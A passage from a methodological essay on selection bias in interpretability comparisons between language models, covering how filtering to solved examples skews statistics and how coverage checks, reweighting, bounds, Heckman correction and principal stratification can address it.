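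In their own study of hidden states, Biran and colleagues included correct cases only if they passed the same shortcut check, and incorrect cases only if the model knew both facts. This selection suits their question of why a model that knows both facts fails to combine them. They concluded that the intermediate answer may appear in the hidden states too late for the remaining layers to use it.

### How SOCRATES compares models of different sizes

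Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, directly address the problem that samples differ between models. They tested 41 models on their dataset, SOCRATES, which has 7,232 two-hop questions. Their main score, "latent composability", is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly without writing out the intermediate answer, among those where it knows both single facts.

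Before testing, they removed questions whose starting entity and final answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, since a model might have learned that link directly. They also removed any question that relied on a single fact none of the open models could recall when asked about it separately, because they took this as a sign of an error in the data or an obscure fact. The models under test therefore had some influence on which questions the dataset contains.

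The paper gives the number of correct two-hop answers and the score for its two best models, so we can estimate each model's sample size.

| Model | Correct two-hop answers | Latent composability | Implied sample | Share of the 7,232 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 434 | 8.4% | about 5,170 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 438 | 7.6% | about 5,760 | 80% |

GPT-4o has slightly more correct answers but a lower score, because about 600 more questions passed its filter. So two models with almost the same number of successes can still have noticeably different samples.

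To compare models of different sizes, Yang and colleagues use a different score, "comparative latent composability". They keep a question only if every model being compared knows both single facts and none triggers the exclusions for guesses and unusable answers. They call it "misleading" to compare scores from different subsets of questions. Their shared set differs from the common set defined earlier, which contains questions that every model solves.

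On these shared questions, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini, or 118 more correct answers. That implies a shared set of about 1,760 questions, less than a third of GPT-4o's own sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points, or 31 answers, which implies a shared set of about 1,290. The larger models also scored higher in the other families tested this way. So differences in the question samples don't fully explain the larger models' modest advantage. The paper doesn't report how GPT-4o performs on the roughly 4,000 questions in its own sample that were excluded from the comparison with GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell how different those questions are.

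#### The mix of questions

The mix of questions matters because scores vary widely with the type of bridging entity. When the bridging entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where someone was born, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 percent and GPT-4o 84.5 percent. When it was a year, as in a question about who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born, the models scored 6.7 and 5.7 percent, respectively. Of the 7,232 questions, 166 have a country as the bridging entity and 6,975 have a year.

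Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each solve 80 percent of the country questions and 5 percent of the year questions for which they can recall the facts. The stronger model can recall the facts for 150 country questions and 5,000 year questions, so it solves 370 of 5,150, or 7.2 percent. The weaker model can recall the facts for the same 150 country questions but only 1,500 year questions, so it solves 195 of 1,650, or 11.8 percent. The weaker model looks better because it can recall the facts for fewer of the hard questions.

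The published results don't show this pattern, since models that know more single facts tended to score higher. Claude's lead over GPT-4o also has a simpler explanation, which is that Claude did better on the year questions that make up most of the dataset. But the example shows why a knowledge filter alone doesn't make scores comparable, even though it doesn't select on the two-hop answer.

#### Removing guesses also selects on the answer

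SOCRATES also has a filter that does depend on the model's two-hop answer. The researchers exclude a question as a possible guess if the model answers it correctly both in full and when the prompt leaves out the starting entity or its link to the bridging entity. They don't exclude a question on this ground if the model gets the full version wrong.

Suppose a model knows the facts for 100 questions and answers 50 correctly, and 20 of those correct answers match its default guess. Excluding those 20 questions leaves 30 correct answers out of 80, or 37.5 percent. If all 20 were guesses, the exclusion fairly removes credit for them. But a model can also combine two facts properly when its default guess happens to be right, and the filter then removes a real success. The size of the effect depends on how often a model's default guess is right, which may differ between models.

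There is still good reason to deal with shortcuts. When Yang and colleagues built a comparison dataset with almost the same mix of question types but without precautions against shortcuts, the average score was about three times as high. They also found that for 85 percent of the questions in an older dataset, the starting entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a large training corpus.

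#### The hidden-state test covers one model

Nearly all the SOCRATES results are accuracy scores. The test of hidden states covers only Mistral 7B and uses questions for which the model recalled both facts correctly, whether or not it combined them correctly. Following Biran and colleagues, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of a description such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. They then checked whether the model produced "1984" in any of three attempts.

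This worked more often for countries than for years, and accuracy was also higher for countries. Keeping only correctly answered questions would have made comparing countries with years much harder, because even the two best models solved only about 6 or 7 percent of the year questions. The paper doesn't compare this internal-state statistic between models of different ability, so we can't tell from it whether the choice of questions would change such a comparison.

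A smaller analysis compares weaker and stronger versions of the same model, using 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B saved during training. The researchers kept 110 two-hop questions for which the model answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point and never appeared to be guessing. The model solved 13 of these two-hop questions at some point, and it started solving 12 of them only after learning both facts. If the researchers had scored each checkpoint only on the facts it already knew, they couldn't have observed this order.

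### What 18 papers on written reasoning keep

Pan and Pan review similar choices in 18 papers on written reasoning. Many of these papers test faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes reflects how it reached its answer. Pan and Pan didn't label whole papers as filtered or unfiltered, because the same paper often uses different filtering rules in different places.

Two studies applied a correctness filter in only some of their analyses. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) searched for shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, but used all retained pairs in a separate analysis of paired questions. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the importance of individual reasoning steps. It used only correct reasoning traces on MMLU, a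 broad multiple-choice exam, but a balanced set of correct and incorrect traces on mathematics problems.

The two behaviour filters described earlier also come from this review. Tutek and colleagues (2025) kept only examples where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, kept only examples where a hint changed the model's answer.

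Keeping only answers that a hint changed can also give models different samples, but the difference depends on how susceptible each model is to hints, not on accuracy alone. Suppose hints change 300 of one model's 1,000 answers and 50 of another's. Comparing how often the models mention the hint then means comparing 300 questions with 50, and the 50 may be those on which the second model's confidence was lowest. The second model may be more accurate, or hints may simply influence it less. Adding the questions a model solved without a hint wouldn't restore the missing cases, because the analysis is about answers that changed.

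Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) used both correctness and behaviour to select cases for testing measures of faithfulness. They kept answers that were correct outright and answers that followed a wrong hint, so a wrong answer could enter the sample only if the model had followed the hint.

Some papers select for correct answers at other stages but don't restrict the main test of a model to the questions it solved. Wang and colleagues (2023) filtered for correct answers when assembling training data, then reported success on the test set. Lyu and colleagues (2023) showed people only correct outputs when asking how plausible the reasoning was, but measured accuracy on the full test set. Mittal and Arike (2026) started from reasoning in which people had judged every step correct, then introduced errors to test whether other models could detect them.

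Several papers didn't filter their main measure by correctness. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) averaged the results of their edited-reasoning tests over all samples, and Bentham and colleagues (2024) measured how often answers with and without written reasoning agreed across the whole dataset.

Pan and Pan chose the papers in order to compare methods, so their review doesn't show how common correctness filters are in the field. Their table lists the rule used in each analysis but not the number of examples each model kept. Readers can use it to identify results that apply only to correct answers, such as those from the Putnam and MMLU analyses, but they can't tell how much the samples differed between models or whether any ranking would have changed.

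## Which checks show that a weaker model was measured on easier examples?

The sets of examples that two models solve can differ in size, in difficulty, or just in which examples they contain. The simplest checks need only a record of which examples each model solved and the value of the statistic on each one. Others need a separate measure of difficulty or several runs of every question.

### Coverage for each model

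A researcher can start by comparing the models' coverage, the share of examples each one solved. If coverage is above 0.9 for every model, selection can't matter much, because each model's average over its solved examples is then within a third of a standard deviation of its average over all examples. If coverage is low or differs a lot between models, further checks are needed.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysAlign*, show how badly low coverage can mislead. They tested ten models on physics diagrams, measuring their answers and not their hidden states. A model might have to read the symbol T and say that it belongs to a cable rather than a rod. One score is the error rate in assigning symbols, counted only among those the model read correctly. InternVL3.5-8B has a lower error rate (50.6 percent) than Kimi-VL-A3B (60.3 percent), but it read only 2.1 percent of the symbols correctly.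 Its score therefore rests on the equivalent of about 9 questions out of 412, compared with about 116 for Kimi-VL. Liang and colleagues advise against ranking models by such a score alone and recommend reporting it with the model's reading accuracy, the number of symbols it read correctly and the number of separate physics problems these came from.

Low coverage doesn't always mean a large gap. In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B assigned symbols correctly 41.3 percent of the time on physics problems it solved and 39.2 percent on problems it failed. The gap equals this 2.1-point difference multiplied by the share of problems the model failed, so it can't exceed 2.1 points even at low coverage.

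Coverage can also be lower for a stronger model than for a weaker one. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how a model weighs an answer suggested by a user or a tool against its own. They needed problems that the model sometimes got right, so they kept arithmetic problems that it solved in 10 to 90 percent of attempts. Of 6,000 problems, this left 890 for Llama-3.1-70B but only 55 for Gemma-4-31B, which could solve nearly all 6,000. A filter for medium difficulty therefore removes the most examples from very strong and very weak models, and the few that remain for a strong model are probably harder than average.

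Kawada and Kellis dealt with the shortage by adding two more sets of problems, which gave every model in their arithmetic tests at least 1,500 usable problems. With only a third of the combined problems, some small effects in the Qwen models were no longer distinguishable from zero. But adding problems only improves precision, and each model was still measured on its own selection of them.

### Equal coverage doesn't mean equal examples

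*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) found that a stronger model does not always solve every task that a weaker one does. The benchmark has 223 workplace tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer, in which the obvious approach is often wrong. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every mandatory criterion.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47. Both models passed 26 tasks, which is 32 percent of the 82 that at least one of them passed. Opus did not pass the other 21 tasks that GPT-5.4 passed, though it would have passed all 47 if it could do everything that GPT-5.4 could.

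Models with nearly equal coverage can differ just as much in which tasks they pass. Qwen 3.5 Plus passed 33 tasks (coverage 0.15) and Kimi K2.5 passed 32 (0.14). Among the eight models that Maloo compared in detail, no pair shared more than 45 percent of the tasks that either had passed, so these two had at most 20 tasks in common. Their coverage alone would not show this difference.

Some of this disagreement may be chance. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Two runs of this model would pass about 50 tasks each and share about 25, or a third of the tasks passed in at least one run. Opus and GPT-5.4 overlap about as much. Maloo argues that a single scale of ability with some noise wouldn't predict so little overlap, but doesn't rule out that explanation. The natural baseline is the overlap between two runs of one model. Whatever the cause, the two models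 solved different sets of tasks, so a statistic averaged over each model's solved set describes different tasks.

Missing data can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In *PhysAlign*, technical failures left GPT-6 Astra and Gemini-3.8-flash with 397 usable questions each out of 412. Liang and colleagues point out that these may not be the same 397 questions. GPT-6 Astra's lead in assigning symbols rose from 4.0 points on the full set to 4.9 points when each model was scored on its own 397.

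### Coverage by difficulty

A researcher can count how many examples each model solved in each difficulty stratum. If the share solved falls faster with difficulty for the weaker model, that suggests its solved examples are easier, as in the three-stratum example, where the weak model solved 90 percent of the easy problems and 5 percent of the hard ones. This difference in difficulty biases the average only if the statistic also changes with difficulty, so the researcher also needs the statistic's mean in each stratum.

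The measure of difficulty can't come from the models being compared. If a researcher calls a problem hard because the weak model failed it, then by definition the weak model solved no hard problems. A property of the problem, such as the number of steps, avoids this but may be crude, as Pan and Pan found with their count of operations.

Liang and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that assigns each symbol to the nearest candidate object in the diagram. They called a question hard if the rule got it wrong. The table shows how three models did on all 412 questions and on the 74 hard ones. The reading accuracy on hard questions is calculated from the published figures.

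| Model | Symbols read correctly, all | Symbols read correctly, hard | Errors after correct reading, all | Errors after correct reading, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.0% | 58.0% | 40.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.8% | 71.0% | 42.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.1% | 85.5% | 19.0% | 34.8% |

All three models made more errors on hard questions, so a filter that removed hard questions would make them look better. But they read the symbols in hard questions at least as well as in the full set. By this measure, keeping only correctly read symbols didn't favour easy questions, even for the weakest model.

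This result is not very precise because there are only 74 hard questions. The rule also measures how misleading a diagram's layout is, which may have little to do with how hard its symbols are to read. Since the filter selects on reading, a measure based on the size or clarity of the symbols would be a better test. Any difficulty measure can miss the selection bias if it is unrelated to whatever makes a model pass the filter.

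#### Estimating difficulty from other models

Another option is to measure difficulty by how often a separate group of models fails each question. This works poorly if different models attempted different questions, because a question attempted only by strong models will look too easy. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, addresses this by estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the probability that model j solves question i is

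P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i))

where θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50 percent chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88 percent chance on one that is two units easier.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulty this way for 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters up to 32 times on each question. They chose models from across a public ranking because similar models would provide little information about very easy or very hard questions. When they left out one model at a time, the results suggested that 12 were enough for stable estimates.

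The estimates are public, so researchers who use one of these benchmarks may not have to run extra models. If one of the compared models is among the 12, repeating the fit without that model would be safer.

This method improves less on failure rates when every model attempts every question equally often. Its simplest form then ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates, so splitting them into easy, medium and hard thirds gives the same strata with either measure.

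It also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. KWBench results cast some doubt on this. Opus passed 50 percent of tasks about advisers with conflicting interests and GPT-5.4 passed almost none, but GPT-5.4 passed 67 percent of consulting tasks and Opus passed almost none. These categories contain few tasks, but if the differences are real, a researcher should also compare coverage by question type.

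A benchmark may have no questions in some range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to such a range can be undetectable no matter how many times researchers repeat the runs. A change in an internal-state statistic could be missed for the same reason.

### The strong model on the weak model's solved set

If the statistic is available on every example, a researcher can recompute the strong model's average using only the examples that the weak model solved. In the three-stratum example, this lowers the strong model's average from 2.25 to 1.41, which equals the weak model's average, so the difference of 0.84 disappears.

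The check can also reveal a real difference. In the variant where the weak model's statistic was 25 percent higher on every problem, the strong model still had the higher solved-only average, 2.25 against 1.76. On the problems the weak model solved, the strong model averaged 1.41, so the weak model's 1.76 was correctly 25 percent higher.

A large change in the strong model's value between the two averages is a warning sign, because the model is the same in both and only the examples can have caused the change.

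Liang and colleagues applied the same principle when they compared models with the nearest-object rule. The rule applied to 1,639 of their 3,341 questions and got 76.8 percent of those right. Qwen3.5-9B got 51.8 percent of the same questions right, a difference of 25 points. Using the model's score on all the questions, 40.5 percent, would have made the difference 36 points, nearly a third of which would have come from comparing different questions.

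This check is harder to apply when neither solved set contains the other. For example, the 47 tasks that GPT-5.4 passed include 21 that Opus didn't pass, and a statistic recomputed for Opus on those 21 may be undefined or mean something else. It then makes sense to run the check in both directions and report how many examples are excluded.

Lucky guesses cause a subtler problem. In the earlier multiple-choice example, the weak model guessed half of its 40 right answers. The guessed answers became readable at layer 32, and the known ones at layer 20. Suppose the strong model, which knew 80 of the 100 answers, knows everything the weak model knows. It would then know the answers to about 15 of the 20 questions the weak model guessed correctly, and guess on the other 5.

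When both models are measured on the 40 questions the weak model solved, the strong model averages layer 21.5 and the weak model layer 26. A difference of 4.5 layers remains, even though both models are equally fast on the facts they know. Matching the examples doesn't ensure that both models solved them in the same way.

### The common set

The common set contains only the examples that every model solved, so using it means that all the models are measured on the same examples. It suits statistics that are meaningful only when a model solves the example.

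*KWBench* also scored the quality of answers on passed tasks. Opus averaged 82.6 percent and GPT-5.4 84.1 percent on the tasks that each passed. On the 26 tasks that both passed, they averaged 81.6 and 81.9 percent, so the difference shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3. These are scores for written answers, but a researcher could make the same comparison with an internal-state statistic.

Both models scored slightly lower on the shared tasks than on their full sets. The calculated averages on tasks that only one model passed were about 83 percent for Opus and about 87 percent for GPT-5.4. So models do not always score highest on the tasks that several of them can do.

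The main drawback of the common set is that it contains only problems the weakest model solved, and often not all of those. In the three-stratum example, 5 of its 135 problems are hard. If the strong model used a different mechanism on hard problems, a comparison on this set would almost certainly miss it. Finding no difference on the common set therefore doesn't show that the models work the same way on the rest of the benchmark.

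The set also shrinks quickly as researchers add models. Opus and GPT-5.4 shared 26 tasks, but all eight models that Maloo compared in detail shared only 2. Adding one weak model to a study can therefore change the values reported for all the others.

Guesses remain a problem here. In the multiple-choice example, the common set would contain about 36 questions. The weak model would average layer 25.4 on them and the strong model 20.4, a slightly larger difference than before.

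### Loosening the definition of success

When a model attempts each question several times, "solved" can mean anything from at least one correct attempt to all correct. A researcher can vary the required number of correct attempts and plot the internal measurement against coverage, the share of questions that count as solved. Each question's value should stay fixed, for example at its average over all attempts, so that only the selection of questions changes.

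Suppose the shares solved in the three-stratum example are instead each problem's chance of being solved in a single attempt. Each model makes five attempts per problem. The statistic is still the same in both models on every problem, and its value over all examples is 2.33.

| A problem counts as solved if | Coverage, weak model | Statistic, weak model | Coverage, strong model | Statistic, strong model |
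|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five attempts are correct | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.93 |
| at least three are correct | 0.44 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 2.30 |
| at least one is correct | 0.72 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

The weak model's value rises by over 70 percent as the definition of "solved" loosens, so the statistic depends on which problems enter the average. A flat curve would be reassuring, at least about the problems the model solves some of the time.

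Comparing the two curves at the same coverage is still unfair, because more of the weak model's problems are easy at any given coverage. The weak model's value at a coverage of 0.72 is lower than the strong model's at 0.56, although the two models are identical on every problem.

The curve also gives no information about problems the model never solves. Even under the loosest definition, the weak model's average excludes about 85 of the 300 problems, 77 of which are hard. Extending the curve to full coverage would mean guessing the statistic's value on those missing problems.

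Allowing more attempts would add some of these problems to the sample, but it would also add lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random ten times has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once. Lucky guesses do little harm if the statistic means the same thing on successes and failures, because the average then approaches its value over all examples. But they are a problem if the statistic is supposed to describe successful reasoning.

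The definition of success probably matters most for weak models. When Cavalin and colleagues required right answers on most versions of a medical question instead of all of them, BioMistral's coverage tripled, while GPT-4o's rose modestly. They measured only answers, so we don't know how a statistic computed from the models' internal states would have changed.

### Selecting on one run and measuring on another

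A model that samples its output at random may solve a question in one run and fail it in the next. A researcher who uses the same run to select questions and to measure the statistic will mostly keep runs in which the computation happened to go well.

Suppose the answer becomes readable at layer 20 in successful runs and at layer 28 in failed ones. A model that succeeds half the time on every question averages layer 24 over all its runs, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time averages layer 20.8. If the researcher measures only successful runs, both models average layer 20. If the researcher instead selects the questions each model solved in one run and measures the layer in a second run, the averages are again 24 and 20.8.

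A large difference between the same-run and separate-run values shows that luck within runs affects the result. The same-run value correctly describes successful runs, but not how the model usually handles those questions.

Kawada and Kellis used this kind of separation when they selected problems of medium difficulty. They sampled 48 answers per problem, used half to decide whether the model's success rate was between 10 and 90 percent, and used the other half to estimate the success rate for the analysis. A problem that a model solves 5 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of at least 3 successes in 24 attempts, which would put it in the selected range with an apparent success rate of at least 12.5 percent. The other 24 attempts still give 5 percent on average, so the selection doesn't inflate the estimate used in the analysis.

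Reusing the first estimate would distort the results near the edges of the range, and Kawada and Kellis warn that it could even make an effect appear to change sign. But separating the estimates adds noise, because it leaves 24 attempts for an estimate instead of 48. This noise tends to make relationships look weaker than they are, and it can shift the estimated point at which an effect changes from positive to negative.

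Using separate runs to select questions and to measure the statistic doesn't remove selection by difficulty, because easy questions are still more likely to pass in the selection run. It also makes no difference to statistics computed from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, such as the layer at which the answer becomes readable. Those states are the same in every run, apart from tiny numerical differences, because random sampling begins only when the model chooses its first output token. For these statistics, the researcher would have to vary the prompt instead, for example by shuffling the answer options, and then select questions on one version and measure the statistic on another.

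## Can the missing examples be corrected for?

If the statistic is defined on failed examples, the simplest remedy is to include them and average over all examples, as Pan and Pan advise. The researcher then needs no assumptions about why the model failed. In the earlier benchmark of 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, the average over all problems is 2.33 readable intermediate results for both models, compared with 2.25 and 1.41 when only solved problems were counted.

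If each measurement takes a lot of computation, as patching can, a random sample of the failures will do:

all-example value ≈ coverage × (mean on solved examples) + (1 − coverage) × (mean on sampled failures)

The weak model failed 165 of the 300 problems. Measuring just 30 of these, picked at random, would remove the gap of 0.93 and give an estimate centred on 2.33, with a standard error of about 0.1.

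Sometimes a model's failures can't be measured. A researcher may have only another team's results for solved examples, or a company may have withdrawn the model before anyone measured its failures. The statistic may also be undefined on failures, which is a separate problem that needs its own solution.

### Standardising to the same mix of difficulty

Suppose the failures have values that nobody recorded. A researcher who knows how hard each problem is can average the solved examples within each difficulty stratum, then combine the strata in the same proportions for both models:

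standardised value = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the chosen mix) × (mean of Y on solved examples in the stratum)

Here Y is the internal-state statistic. If each stratum gets a third of the weight, both models average (1 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2.33, and the false difference disappears.

Inverse-probability weighting does the same thing one example at a time. Each solved example gets the weight w = 1 / P(solved | stratum), so that it also represents the failures in its stratum. The estimate is the sum of w·Y divided by the sum of w.

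| Difficulty | Solved by the weak model | Weight of each | Solved by the strong model | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 1.11 | 95 | 1.05 |
| Medium | 40 | 2.5 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Hard | 5 | 20 | 80 | 1.25 |

The weak model's five hard successes now make up a third of the weight in its average. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. It is 38 for the weak model's 135 solved problems and 264 for the strong model's 265.

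This doesn't reduce precision in the invented example, because Y is the same on every hard problem, but real statistics vary. If Y had a standard deviation of 1 within each stratum, the standard error would be 0.16 for the weak model and 0.06 for the strong one, and the five hard successes would contribute 85 percent of the weak model's sampling variance. Reweighting lost much less precision in Pan and Pan's data. In their GLM-5.3 run, the largest weight was 3.83, and the 515 solved tasks had an effective sample size of 472. Their reweighting still removed only about a quarter to a third of the gap, so imprecision wasn't the main obstacle.

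Merging the medium and hard problems into one stratum would avoid large weights, but it would bring back much of the false difference between the models. The weak model's effective sample size would rise from 38 to 90, while its standardised value would fall to 1.81, against 2.29 for the strong model.

Another option is to use a mix that the weak model covers better, such as the mix in its own solved set. This comparison is fair and avoids a weight of 20, but it is mostly about easy problems.

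If the weak model solves no hard problems, overlap fails and no weighting can help. Its solved examples have Y values of only 1 and 2, so no weighted average of them can reach the true average of 2.33. A smooth curve fitted to the solve rates can hide this problem, because it still gives every solved example an ordinary-looking weight. Dropping the hard stratum for both models, and reporting that it was dropped, is safer than extrapolating. A straight line through 1 and 2 predicts 3 for hard problems, where the true value is 4. With the hard stratum dropped, each model averages 1.5 on the remaining two thirds of the benchmark.

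### Why reweighting leaves part of the gap

Standardisation and inverse-probability weighting both assume that solved and failed examples in the same stratum have the same average Y. Each of the weak model's five hard successes stands in for 20 hard problems, 19 of which the model failed. Suppose those five successes averaged 3 while the 95 failures averaged slightly over 4, so that the stratum's true mean was still 4. The standardised value would then be 2.0 instead of 2.33. In general

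remaining error = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the chosen mix) × (selection gap inside the stratum)

Reweighting changes nothing in the earlier shortcut example, which is the extreme case, because all of its problems were equally hard and so every solved example gets the same weight. Model A still appears to use the mechanism on 67 percent of problems and model B on 100 percent, although the true figures are 50 and 20 percent.

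A better measure of difficulty should make the problems within a stratum more alike, but the better it predicts success, the less solved and unsolved examples overlap in difficulty. If it predicted success perfectly, the model would solve every example in some strata and none in the others, leaving no solved examples to represent the failures in those strata.

### How far off could the value be?

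A researcher who doesn't want to assume anything about the failures can work out the worst cases. If Y must lie between a minimum and a maximum, the all-example value lies between

coverage × (solved-only value) + (1 − coverage) × minimum

and

coverage × (solved-only value) + (1 − coverage) × maximum

Suppose Y can range from 0 to 4. The weak model has a coverage of 0.45 and a solved-only value of 1.41, so its all-example value lies between 0.63 and 2.83. The strong model's range, 1.98 to 2.45, falls inside the weak model's, so the solved examples alone don't show which model has the higher all-example value.

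The width of the range is the share of failures times the width of the scale, and a bigger benchmark doesn't shrink it. In Ait Hou and colleagues' counting study, OLMo 2 32B solved 157 of 520 lists, and the probe read the right number on 154 of them. Based on the solved lists alone, the probe's accuracy over all 520 could be anywhere from 29.6 to 99.4 percent. Its actual accuracy was 96.2 percent.

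Economists have the same problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied the government's randomised evaluation of Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Worst-case bounds of this type, which Lee takes from Horowitz and Manski, allowed for any effect from a 75 percent fall in wages to an 80 percent rise.

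Knowledge about the statistic can narrow the range. If easy, medium and hard problems can't have more than 1, 2 and 4 intermediate results respectively, the weak model's upper limit drops from 2.83 to 2.33. If the researcher also assumes that the statistic averages at least as high on failures as on successes, because the failed problems are mostly harder, the lower limit rises from 0.63 to 1.41. That assumption would be wrong if the model tends to fail by stopping before it forms the intermediate results.

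Some statistics have no natural limits. A patching effect, for example, has a denominator that can be close to zero, so its worst-case range can be infinite. By contrast, a layer number can't exceed the depth of the network, and a probe's accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's selection model tries to correct for unmeasured causes that affect both success and the statistic. It can therefore deal, in principle, with the part of the gap that reweighting leaves. It consists of two equations:

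Y = a + b·D + e

solved if c + d·D + k·Z + u > 0

D is difficulty, Z is something else that affects success, and e and u are everything the researcher didn't measure. The model assumes that e and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If e has standard deviation σ and u has standard deviation 1, the average among solved examples is

mean of Y, given D and Z = a + b·D + ρ·σ·λ

where λ = φ(t) / Φ(t), t = c + d·D + k·Z, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ is the area to its left. The last term is the selection gap at that level of D and Z.

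The researcher first uses all the examples, including failures, to predict success, which gives λ for each one. They then regress Y on D and λ over the solved examples only. The average of the fitted a + b·D over the whole benchmark estimates the all-example value.

An example without D and Z shows how large the correction can be. A model that solves 45 percent of the examples has λ = 0.88, and one that solves 88 percent has λ = 0.22. If ρ were −0.5 for both, the first model's solved-only values would be too low by 0.44 standard deviations and the second's by 0.11.

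The difficulty is finding a Z that changes the chance of success but isn't related to Y in any other way, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. Without such a variable, λ depends on D alone, and the regression can separate their effects only because λ is a slightly curved function of D. Small departures from the normal distribution can then change the answer a lot. Lee had many background variables that predicted employment but rejected this approach for Job Corps because each might also have affected wages directly.

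Good candidates are scarce for language models too. Question length, topic and the fame of the people mentioned all affect success, but they probably affect the hidden states as well. The number of spellings the scorer accepts is more promising because it changes nothing inside the model, but famous people tend to have more accepted spellings and easier questions. Even with a convincing Z, the correction would still need Y to be roughly normal around its predicted value, and a count of one to four intermediate results isn't.

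### When failures have no value to recover

All these corrections assume that Y exists on the failures, whether or not anyone measured it. If Y is the layer at which the right answer first ranks top, it may not exist on a failure, because the right answer may never rank top. Medical statisticians call this problem "truncation by death". In a trial that measures quality of life after two years, some patients die before then. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that their quality of life is undefined rather than missing, so there is no value to fill in.

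The framework he uses comes from Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. It sorts patients by whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. These groups, called principal strata, don't depend on which treatment a patient actually receives. Rubin gives an invented example:

| Patient would survive | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
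|---|---|---|---|
| either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| only if treated | 40% | 600 | undefined |
| only if untreated | 20% | undefined | 800 |
| neither way | 20% | undefined | undefined |

The treatment's effect on quality of life is defined only for patients who would survive with or without it, and for them it is +200. But treated survivors average 700, because two thirds of them come from the second row, while untreated survivors average 750, so comparing survivors would make the treatment look harmful.

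Scoring death as zero doesn't fix this. If the four groups were equally large, the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0, even though the only group with a value under both conditions benefits. Assigning the last layer to every example whose answer never ranks first is a similar choice.

Nobody in a trial can observe the principal strata directly, because a treated patient who survives might have lived or died without the treatment. Rubin's preferred remedy is to collect measurements before treatment that predict both survival and quality of life. In his example, a good enough measurement identifies every stratum.

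With language models, a researcher can run both models on the same questions and see which ones both solve. If a statistic exists only on solved examples, both models have a value only on this common set, so no correction can extend the comparison beyond it.

The parallel with medicine is looser if the models sample their answers at random. A patient's principal stratum is assumed to be a fixed trait, but whether an example belongs to the common set would then depend partly on chance.

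### When trimming bounds are still useful

Sometimes the researcher can't tell which examples both models solved. For instance, two teams may each have tested one model on a separate random sample from the same benchmark, and each published how the statistic was distributed over the examples its model solved. Lee's method for wages can then bound the difference between the models on the examples that both would solve.

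The method relies on two assumptions. The samples must be comparable, which random assignment ensures in a trial, and the strong model must solve everything that the weak one does. Lee's counterpart to the second assumption, known as monotonicity, is that training moves people's employment in only one direction. *Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection*, a later extension of the method, explains that under monotonicity only the trained workers' average wage needs bounds. Everyone who has a job without training would also have one with it, so the average wage of untrained workers is already the average for people who would work either way.

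In the three-stratum example, the weak model's solved-only value of 1.41 is likewise its value on the common set. The strong model solves 88 percent of the examples and the weak one 45 percent, so about 51 percent of the strong model's solved examples belong to the common set. The researcher doesn't know which ones and so considers the two extremes:

1. Keep the 51 percent with the lowest Y, which average 1.30.
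2. Keep the 51 percent with the highest Y, which average 3.19.

The difference between the models on the common set therefore lies between −0.11 and +1.78. The true difference is 0, so the bounds are correct but not very informative. Trimming within each difficulty stratum shrinks the range to zero here, because Y is constant within strata. On real data, the range would shrink by less.

The bounds are tightest when the two models have similar coverage, because the researcher then trims little. Low coverage alone does not widen them. Ninety weeks after random assignment in the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54 percent of people, yet Lee's estimated range for the programme's effect on wages was only 4.2 to 4.3 percent. At the end of the four-year follow-up, the worst-case bounds ran from −75 to +80 percent, while trimming made it possible to rule out effects below −3.7 percent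 and above 11.2 percent.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for language models, as the modest overlap between Opus and GPT-5.4 in Maloo's workplace benchmark suggests. Rubin's medical example, where the true effect is +200, shows what can happen when such assumptions are false. Bounds that use neither monotonicity nor any other ordering of the groups run from −200 to 200, which just includes the true effect. Adding assumptions gives narrower ranges that all exclude it: −150 to 0 under monotonicity, −100 to 150 if patients who would survive either way are assumed to be healthier than those who survive only under one condition, and −50 to 0 under both assumptions.

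### What brain imaging tried

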